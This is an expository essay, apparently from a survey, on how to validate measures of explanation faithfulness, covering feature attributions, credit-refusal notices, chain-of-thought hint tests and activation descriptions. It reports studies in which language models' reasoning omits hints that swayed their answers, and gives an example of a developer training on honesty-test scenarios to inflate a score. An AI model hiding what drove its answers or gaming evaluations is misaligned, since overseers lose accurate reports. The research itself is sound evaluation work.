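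One attribution for the film review might give "brilliant" and "superb" 0 each and "moving" 0.3. Another might give the same words 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. If the tester removes one word at a time, the first attribution predicts every drop correctly and has an infidelity of 0, while the second has an infidelity of about 0.04. If the tester removes "brilliant" and "superb" together, the score drops by 0.5. The second attribution predicts this drop and has an infidelity of 0, while the first predicts no drop and has an infidelity of 0.25. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best attribution depends on which changes the tester chooses, and that several well-known explanation methods are each the best for some choice.

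According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many attributions rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. The example also violates this assumption, because "brilliant" matters only when "superb" is missing, and no single number for "brilliant" can express that.

### Disagreement on real data

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the words in a text, using seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Attention scores are weights that the model computes when it combines information from different words. Gradient scores show how much a slight change in a word's numerical representation would alter the output. LIME removes words in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. These are the figures for film reviews, with the two faithfulness measures averaged over rationales of five lengths, from the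 top 1% to the top 50% of the text:

| Method | Agreement with people's marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .417 | .129 | .097 |
| Gradient | .385 | .142 | .112 |
| LIME | .280 | .187 | .093 |
| Random scores | .259 | .058 | .330 |

LIME agreed with people only slightly better than random scores did, yet it did best on both measures of faithfulness. This is good evidence that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, although LIME has an advantage on these measures because it estimates importance by removing words and checking how the output changes, as both measures do.

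Attention had better sufficiency than gradients but worse comprehensiveness in five of the seven datasets. The differences in sufficiency were small, at most .015, and DeYoung and colleagues report no margins of error for them, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Still, on those five datasets, a developer choosing between attention and gradients would have picked a different one depending on which measure they used.

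### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a more general proof that the three measures conflict. They construct a model with four features and three explanations of the same output, and each measure ranks a different explanation first. They then describe every measure by three choices: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original (the comparisons), what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison (the assessment), and how the tester combines the results into one number (the aggregation).

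| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared difference between predicted and actual drop (smaller is better) | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the replaced features' importance values | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in score (larger is better) | None needed |
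| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in score (smaller is better) | None needed |
| Prediction gap on important features | Inputs with the top-ranked features randomly changed | Size of the change in either direction (larger is better) | Mean |

Small differences in the table can matter a lot. Suppose a mostly positive review contains the word "dull", and removing it raises the score from 0.80 to 0.95. Comprehensiveness for "dull" is −0.15, which counts against including it in the rationale. Under a measure that counts changes in either direction, the same 0.15 counts in favour of including it. The right measure depends on whether the explanation is supposed to list the reasons for the positive verdict or everything that affected the score.

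Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They exclude tests that change the model, for example by retraining it without the features rated as important in an explanation.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that researchers often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use "sufficiency", one such term, to mean how often a model makes the same prediction for other inputs that fit an explanation. If the explanation for classifying a photograph as savannah is that it "contains a zebra", its sufficiency is how often the model classifies other photographs with zebras as savannah. This depends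 on the collection of photographs, so the same explanation of the same model could have almost perfect sufficiency for wildlife photographs and much lower sufficiency for pictures taken in zoos.

### One incomplete requirement, rival concepts or error?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might disagree. Researchers might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They might agree on what to measure but measure it with different errors. Or they might share a general but incomplete requirement and fill in the missing details differently.

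They support the last of these. All eight measures apply the same standard, since each checks a claim about the model against the scores the model gives, but the claims differ. Measurement error doesn't explain the differences either, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness would still give conflicting results for the film review if a tester calculated both perfectly. In Adcock and Collier's levels, the measures share a background concept but rest on different systematised concepts.

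Shanklin and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on their framework. A highlighted word can't be accurate or inaccurate by itself because it isn't a definite claim. Highlighting "brilliant" could mean that the word is enough to support the prediction, or that the prediction depends on it. Someone has to specify which meaning is intended before anyone can check the explanation, and that choice should depend on how people will use it.

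This second argument seems right for highlighted words and importance values. The first is weaker because the framework includes only measures that compare scores, and such measures can be expected to share a standard based on scores.

Two programs can follow the scoring rule for film reviews but check for words in a different order. One looks for "brilliant" first and searches for "superb" only if "brilliant" is missing. The other starts with "superb". They give every review the same score, so any measure based on scores must treat them alike. But when a review contains both words, the first program relies only on "brilliant" and the second only on "superb". According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Anyone who rejects that assumption and wants an explanation to describe the steps inside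 the program has a competing concept of faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues mention this sort of rival and limit their conclusion to the measures they studied. For those measures, their view implies that a developer whose measures disagree should decide what the explanation is supposed to tell its users, rather than average the measures or look for the one true measure.

### Reasons for refusing credit

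Shanklin and colleagues try this out on a case where the law requires an explanation. A US lender that refuses credit must either tell the applicant the principal reasons or say that they can ask for them. In its official interpretation of the rules, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

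Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, propose a way to choose the reasons. They compare the refused applicant with an approved one, called the reference, and divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. For two factors, the first factor's share is

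½[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½[f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

where f is the score, D stands for the refused applicant's value and A for the approved applicant's value. The first bracket gives the effect of changing the first factor while the second keeps the refused applicant's value, and the second bracket gives the effect while the second factor has the approved applicant's value. With more factors, the method averages over every order in which one could change them. The result is the factor's Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

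In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
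| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but the applicant would gain more from correcting either of the omitted factors, credit history or utilisation. If the applicant's predicted risk of default were 50%, correcting either omitted factor would reduce it to about 2%, compared with 5% for delinquency and 8% for inquiries. A lender that accepts risks up to 3% would approve the loan if either omitted factor were corrected, but not if only delinquency or only inquiries were. If the high utilisation were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

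Dividing the joint effect is reasonable because it makes the Shapley values add up to 9.5, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference. The figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. The Shapley notice is correct if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, but the rules don't define the term that way. Lawmakers wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications, and the second aim supports using the last column.

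However, ranking factors by the last column isn't always right. Suppose the model adds 4 if the applicant has a short history or high utilisation, and adds no more for having both. Correcting only one of them would change nothing, so the last column would show 0 for each, although together they add more than any other factor. The Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, so they don't show whether an applicant has to fix only one of the two problems or both.

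### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference applicant also affects the reasons. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use a very strong applicant, with values at or near the maximum, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. One method suggested in the official rules also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, though another uses all applicants.

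Even then, the explanation can depend on which applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53%. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency made the largest contribution. They then kept the model and the applicant the same, but used only narrowly passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories. This group's average utilisation was 27%, and revolving credit, such as credit cards, became the largest contribution.

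Both groups had narrowly passed, so choosing a reference group near the cutoff doesn't determine which reason should come first. A lender could defend the broad group as the usual standard for approval, or the narrower group as a way to show what would have helped someone with this payment history. If the lender reports only the leading reason, the applicant can't tell which group was used for the comparison.

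### Defining the problem first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think that researchers have worked in the wrong order. Researchers usually invent a method and then look for uses for it, so the method ends up defining what "important" means. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem that defines a correct answer. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and only afterwards work on improvements such as making explanations more stable.

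Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to an outcome but helps a model predict it. Suppose an illness raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but blood pressure also rises with age. A patient's reading is 30 points above the baseline for young, healthy people, and 20 of those points are due to age. A good model subtracts the 20 and attributes the other 10 to the illness. Without the patient's age, it would attribute all 30 points to the illness.

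Removing the patient's age changes the output, so many explanation methods will assign importance to age, and measures such as comprehensiveness will score that explanation as faithful. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that older people are more likely to have the illness. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME and gradients can assign importance to such variables. For the uses they discuss, including checking models and making scientific discoveries, they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with what the model predicts.

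The same problem arises when an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be adjusting another measurement for a difference between the sexes. The auditor can't determine which from an attribution alone, even one that is perfectly faithful to the model's scores, because the answer also depends on how the features are related in the data.

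This is a strong objection to using faithful explanations as evidence about the world, but it has less force against using them to explain a decision. If a credit model raises an applicant's risk score because of a factor unrelated to default, that factor still contributed to the refusal, and the applicant may have good reason to dispute it. The condition is right for a scientist but wrong for a credit notice, because the rules require the notice to include the factors "actually considered or scored", and a method that met the condition would have to leave this one out.

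Haufe and colleagues can accept this, because they expect different uses to need different definitions of a correct explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov separate two of them for credit. Suppose applicants whose records match a particular applicant's, apart from revolving credit, have a 10% risk of default, and the risk is 20% once the lender also knows this applicant's revolving credit. The odds rise from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, measures what the information adds about default. It doesn't show why this applicant scored worse than an approved one, and Sudjianto and Burakov state that it isn't a reason for refusal.

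A formal definition of the two-reason notice can handle both of the cases that caused trouble above. Suppose the lender defines the problem as finding the two factors that would lower the score most if the applicant corrected both. When history and utilisation count only together, the answer is delinquency plus either one of them, which would lower the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the Shapley notice. When either one is enough for the full penalty, the answer is delinquency and inquiries, since correcting history and utilisation would lower the log-odds by only 4. This definition is the same as comprehensiveness, except that the lender replaces the factors with an approved applicant's values instead of deleting them.

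But this definition serves only the aim of helping applicants. In the first case, the notice would include either history or utilisation, but not both. If the omitted factor were a stand-in for race, leaving it out would defeat the aim of discouraging discrimination. A lender could use a different definition for that aim, but no formula can determine how much of a short notice to give to each aim.

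Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted, and they recommend seeking agreement among the professions involved. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the lender should justify its choices by referring to the law and the purposes of the notice. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Haufe and colleagues ask for precise definitions and Shanklin and colleagues ask for reasons for choosing them.

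Stating a question precisely can also show that the available data cannot answer it. Haufe and colleagues describe work on finding the smallest change to a person's circumstances that would reverse a model's decision. After stating the problem formally, researchers proved that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of how the circumstances affect one another, which lenders, for example, rarely have.

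A definition is most useful if the lender commits to it in advance. Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can make a method look especially faithful by choosing a favourable measure, and that a company obliged to explain a decision can exploit disagreements between methods to give almost any explanation it wants. A lender would find this much harder if it published its reference applicant and its rule for choosing reasons before refusing anyone.

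## How can a measure of explanation accuracy itself be checked?

Even if a lender publishes in advance the rule it will use to choose reasons, the rule may be bad. The rule is hard to check because nobody has a list of a large model's true reasons to compare explanations with. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, as psychologists do with traits they can't observe.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
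|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: measure again with other random choices or other inputs | The score isn't mostly noise | The measure may be consistently wrong |
| Agreement with other measures | The measures respond to something in common | They may share a flaw |
| Uninformed baseline: score random explanations, or see how well people or models do without any explanation | The explanation adds information | The information may not concern the model's reasons |
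| Known reasons: build a model that relies on a chosen feature, or plant a reason in the input | The measure works in that case | It may fail on reasons that nobody planted |
| Prediction: use the explanation to forecast behaviour on new inputs | The explanation says something true about behaviour | The steps inside the model may differ from the ones described |

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied the first two checks to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification, and a saliency metric scores the map's accuracy. Using reliability statistics from psychological testing, they found that these metrics could be too inconsistent to rank explanation methods reliably. If a method comes first on half the images and last on the other half, its average score is a poor predictor of how it will do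 on the next image. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) used measurement theory in a similar way in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, which covers explanations that describe a language model using the concepts it represents internally.

### What deleting words does to a score

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and many similar measures require the tester to delete part of the input, which often leaves text unlike any the model was trained on. Suppose a model gives "The acting is brilliant" a score of 0.9 for being positive. Deleting the last word leaves "The acting is", which scores 0.5, while replacing it with "adequate" gives a score of 0.7. "Brilliant" seems to contribute 0.4 by the first test and 0.2 by the second, but part of the larger drop may have come from the sentence being incomplete.

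This can change which explanation scores best. An explanation that highlights "is" might get a good comprehensiveness score merely because the model handles sentences without verbs poorly. A tester can allow for this by also deleting random words. If any deletion causes a drop of about 0.2, only the drop beyond that is evidence about a particular word.

Natural replacements avoid broken sentences, but their own meanings affect the result. "Adequate" is faint praise, for example, and "dreadful" would have produced a much larger drop. Retraining the model on texts with gaps would make the gaps familiar, but the tester would then be studying a different model.

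### The hint test

Among explanations for language models, researchers have studied the chain of thought most, and they often measure its faithfulness with the hint test. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The tester keeps the case only if the model switches to that option. The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

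In one version of the known-reasons check, the tester plants one of the reasons for a model's answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that when hints swayed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

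The test covers only the planted reason. A chain of thought that mentions the professor passes, even if the model made up everything else in it. The test also excludes cases where the hint made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Some of the switches may not be due to what the hint says, since any added sentence can change a model's answer. A tester could estimate how many by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

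The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which hints are used and which text is searched. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own tests of 12 open models, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but a final answer is usually a summary, so it may leave out the hint along with many other details.

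Success on hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a faithfulness training method that produced a gain of 35 percentage points on a hint test but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

### Three ways of marking the same reasoning

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify 10,276 cases from the same 12 models in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The first was a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, called the pipeline, applied the same patterns, then sent the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. The third was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to assess whether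 the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the patterns, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet. The pipeline could never score below the patterns because its panel could not overturn a pattern match. The patterns' figure is uncertain, since Young's results by type of hint imply about 82%. The other two figures are consistent throughout, so the comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet is more dependable.

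| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | .06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | .11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | .36 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | .35 |
| Clue about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | .42 |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% | .28 |

The choice of classifier affects both which hints models seem to hide and how the models rank. Under the pipeline, models acknowledge opinion hints most often, but under Sonnet these hints come fourth out of five. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at .67, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .16 to .90.

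Young concludes that faithfulness is a family of related constructs and that the gap between classifiers isn't measurement error. The classifiers disagree, for example, about responses that mention that a professor suggested B, analyse the chemistry, and report that the analysis also leads to B. The patterns count such a response as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

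Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. A mention of the hint is enough for someone who wants to know whether a reader could spot it. Sonnet's stricter marking is better for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The model chose a different answer without the hint, so the text's account of reaching B independently is probably false.

Some of the disagreement could be error. For example, a model wrote that answer D best fitted "the expected format", and Sonnet took this as a reference to a metadata hint, which seems generous. A fixed list of patterns will also miss unusual wordings. Young had no human labels, so the study can't separate mistakes from differences in definition.

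Campbell and Fiske's design could help show whether a gap between two measures reflects different constructs or measurement error. Two judge models would each mark every case for whether the text mentions the hint and, separately, for whether it presents the hint as a reason. If the judges agreed with each other on both questions but the answers to the two questions differed, that would be good evidence of two constructs. If the judges disagreed on the same question, much of the gap would be error.

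Young recommends using at least two classifiers, publishing their instructions and reporting the range of results. This is affordable, since marking all 10,276 cases with Sonnet cost $48.99. But if the classifiers that produced the lowest and highest results, 69.7% and 82.6%, measured different things, the range between them isn't a margin of error around one true value.

### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

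Another way to test whether two measures share a construct is to train a model to score well on one and check whether its score on the other improves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models and several measures of faithfulness in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They left out the hint test because it is sensitive to the classifier.

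In four of the measures, the tester alters the chain of thought and records what happens to the answer. The tester cuts the reasoning short, inserts a mistake, replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, or paraphrases the first part. The first three alterations should make the original answer less likely if the model relies on its reasoning, but a paraphrase should make no difference. In another measure, the tester makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one step and checks whether the answer changes.

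Training on one of the first four measures improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on another. If the training had moved the other scores up or down at random, about 36 of each 72 would have improved. Training on the unlearning measure improved other measures more often, in 47 of 55 cases, not counting one training run that Sun and colleagues excluded.

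Gains on the inserted-mistake measure often came with worse scores on paraphrasing, which declined in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that an answer should change when a mistake is inserted but stay the same when the text is paraphrased, so a model swayed by any change in wording would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. When Sun and colleagues combined two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the early-cutting score rose from .121 to .376, but the paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of 0, from −.022 to −.040.

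These measures partly overlap, but a developer who improves one can't assume that the model's reasoning has become more faithful in general. Even if improving one measure had consistently improved the others, that wouldn't have shown that the measures are valid. Replacing a chain of thought with filler creates unnatural input, as deleting words from a review does, and a model could score well on several measures just by reacting to that unnaturalness. Sun and colleagues don't claim to validate any of the measures, and they note that no gold standard exists.

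### A measure that ranked two models the wrong way

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compare their measures with an outside standard. They argue that information should pass from the prompt to the chain of thought to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. This gives three requirements: the reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and be necessary for the model to reach that answer.

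One measure of how much a model needs its reasoning compares the probabilities it normally gives the possible answers with those it gives when it can't access the reasoning while answering. A larger difference supposedly means that the model depends more on the reasoning. Another measure calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the representation of each word, and then what share of the total sensitivity comes from the reasoning.

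The test used two models and questions on which a hint had changed their answers. Four leading language models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The measure that blocked access to the reasoning gave the opposite ranking, by a statistically significant margin. A measure can therefore find a significant difference between two models and still rank them in the wrong order.

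Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable on its own. They also found that a related measure, which blocks access to the prompt, depended strongly on how certain a model already was of its answer. However, the judges assessed whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence, while the blocking measure is supposed to show whether the model needs its reasoning. Jia and colleagues describe these two properties as logically independent. A model could acknowledge a hint in its reasoning and still take its answer straight from the prompt, in which case both results would be right.

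The sensitivity measures have also passed only a weak test. It used two models, so a measure that ordered them at random would be right half the time. A test with more models and a separate standard for each of the three requirements would be much more informative.

### Removing concepts from inside the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test chains of thought by altering a model's internal activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active features, which they treat as concepts. The model answers each question once directly and once after a chain of thought. They find the concepts active in both runs, remove them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

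In well-chosen controls, removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts had almost no effect, even when the random ones had a similar total strength. This shows that the shared concepts matter to the answer. But overlap alone is a poor measure, because 54% of cases with above-average overlap had an above-average causal effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

But the test doesn't establish that the chain of thought affects the answer. Suppose a model ignores its written reasoning and works out the answer from the question both times. The two runs would probably share many concepts, and removing them would lower the probability of the answer. The model could then score as very faithful even though its written reasoning had no influence. Wang and colleagues also used only questions that the model answered the same way in both runs, which excludes every case where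 the written reasoning changed the answer.

### Descriptions of internal activations

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary language. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A passport number, for example, identifies a person without describing them.

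In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders released by Anthropic. A language model that saw only the autoencoders' descriptions could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions carried a lot of information. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the descriptions' claims. For a text that gave someone's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different invented names.

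When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. Both may have increased because training continued, but a better reconstruction score didn't mean more accurate claims. One limitation of their measure is that it would count a correct claim as unsupported if the claim described a thought that the model had but that wasn't in the text.

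Researchers need a baseline that uses only the input text to tell whether a description reveals anything about a model's internal processing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% correct, the same as the model given just the text. With Ministral 8B, the better method got 61% and the text alone got 68%. Good results on such questions therefore can't show that a method extracts anything from the activations beyond the input. Li and colleagues also found that descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study.

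Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either.

Whether the descriptions beat the baseline therefore depends on which model reads the text. For an auditor who wants to know the blogger's age, giving the text to the stronger model is the better method. But another model's correct guess doesn't show whether Qwen has picked up on the age. The descriptions may help answer that question, provided they aren't the describing model's own guesses.

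Bazzani and Mossing also tracked these results during training. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing unspoken steps in mathematics. The reconstruction score kept improving, so it would not have revealed this decline.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Karvonen and colleagues check explanations by testing whether they help predict behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This supports the explanation that the parameter names caused the mistake.

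The researchers automated the procedure and produced thousands of such explanations for behaviour that nobody had planted. To test interpretability tools, they gave a strong language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. The model had either the transcript alone or the help of one of three tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder.

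None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictor models from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only 0.6% of the edits that mattered had an autoencoder description stating that one caused the other.

The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that have no connection to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually part of the prompt and doesn't stand out. A tool's success on models whose reasons are known is therefore weak evidence that it will work on ordinary ones.

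Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need a tool's prediction. The tools might still help where no clean experiment is possible, such as in finding out whether a model's unspoken awareness of a test affected its answer. But nobody can check the tools in those cases, so their failure where they can be checked is a reason to trust them less.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

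*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the data don't remove it. It should also predict what the model will do under new conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the proposal among recent calls for higher scientific standards.

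An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the third standard is needed. A model translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron (a single unit in the network) that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron responds to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to male gender, which wouldn't. Repeating the analysis on similar sentences won't help, but the two explanations predict different results for a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

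Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets them all. Attention scores fail all three. Probes count as reproducible but get a "maybe" for the other two, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, made without a stated scoring rule, so other experts might rate the methods differently.

The explanation of Gemma's mistake with randomNum is only a claim about behaviour, but it does well by these standards. Changing the parameter names could have left the error rate unchanged, each rate comes from 30 responses, and the explanation predicts that other names suggesting a range will cause the same error.

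A claim about a model's internal steps has to predict what happens when one of them is changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced it with a feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had been recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have changed its answer.

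## Do the consequences of using a test bear on its validity?

An accurate test can still do harm, because people use tests to decide which model to release or which applicant to refuse. Educational researchers have disagreed for decades about whether such effects count against a test's validity or raise a separate question.

### The dispute among testing experts

Messick included consequences in validity. He thought that judging how well a test does its job requires finding out its effects, including unintended ones. For example, supporters of practical exams promise that the exams will improve teaching. Messick would treat better teaching as one of the predictions in the exam's nomological network, so a finding that teaching got worse would be evidence about what the scores mean.

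He added that a bad effect counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test. Suppose pupils from poor families do badly in a science exam and lose university places. If they knew the science but couldn't follow the difficult prose of the questions, the exam is at fault. If their schools taught them less science and the exam shows this accurately, the lost places are a problem of social policy. On this view, a bad effect is mainly a reason to look for a fault in the test.

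Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher, put more weight on use in her 1997 article *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity*. Anyone who bases a decision on a test also claims that the decision will do some good. Suppose a school makes some five-year-olds start a year late because of their scores on a readiness test. If those children later do no better than similar children who started on time, the scores don't justify the delay, even if they rank the children's readiness correctly.

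W. James Popham disagreed the same year in *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*. He wanted test makers and users to study consequences, but to use "validity" only for the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. If a test correctly shows that a pupil can't add fractions, that conclusion is still accurate when a teacher uses it to humiliate the pupil. Borsboom and colleagues reached a similar position from their causal account, since a test's social effects don't affect whether the trait causes the scores.

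Messick answered the complaint that values overload the concept of validity by saying that values were already part of it, because names such as "intelligence" and "competence" express approval, and people act on them. The same is true of "honesty". A buyer who reads that a model scored 97% for honesty will probably trust the model more than if the score were called "absence of explicit falsehoods in written scenarios". Popham could reply that a misleading name leads people to inaccurate conclusions, which his definition already covers.

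### When an honesty test becomes a training target

Suppose a researcher writes an honesty test like MASK and tries it on 20 models whose developers have never seen it. The researcher also checks samples of the models' conversations with customers and finds that models with lower scores lie more often. One developer then trains its model on thousands of scenarios like those in the test. The model's score rises from 75% to 97%, but the model lies in 3 of every 100 customer conversations, as it did before.

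Everyone in the dispute can agree that the 97% doesn't show this model is honest. Popham would call the conclusion inaccurate. Borsboom and colleagues could say that practice, not honesty, now produces the high score. Messick would call the effect of practice construct-irrelevant variance. None of them needs a special kind of validity to identify the fault. The scores of the other 19 models are as good as before.

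Their definitions do make a difference earlier, when the researcher is about to publish the test and expects developers to train on it. By Popham's definition, the test is valid when it is published, and the researcher has a separate duty to consider how developers will use it. Messick included potential consequences as well as actual ones, partly so that testers could act before harm occurred. For instance, the researcher could keep half of the scenarios secret and later compare each model's scores on the two halves. The secret half would have to differ in style as well as wording, or the training might raise scores on both halves.

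Popham could recommend the same precaution. But if a journal or regulator asks only for evidence of validity, a researcher who follows Messick has to mention the expected training, while one who follows Popham can leave it out. That is a good practical reason for the wider definition. The narrower definition usefully separates whether a score is accurate from whether anyone should use it, and it works well as long as someone is responsible for answering both questions.

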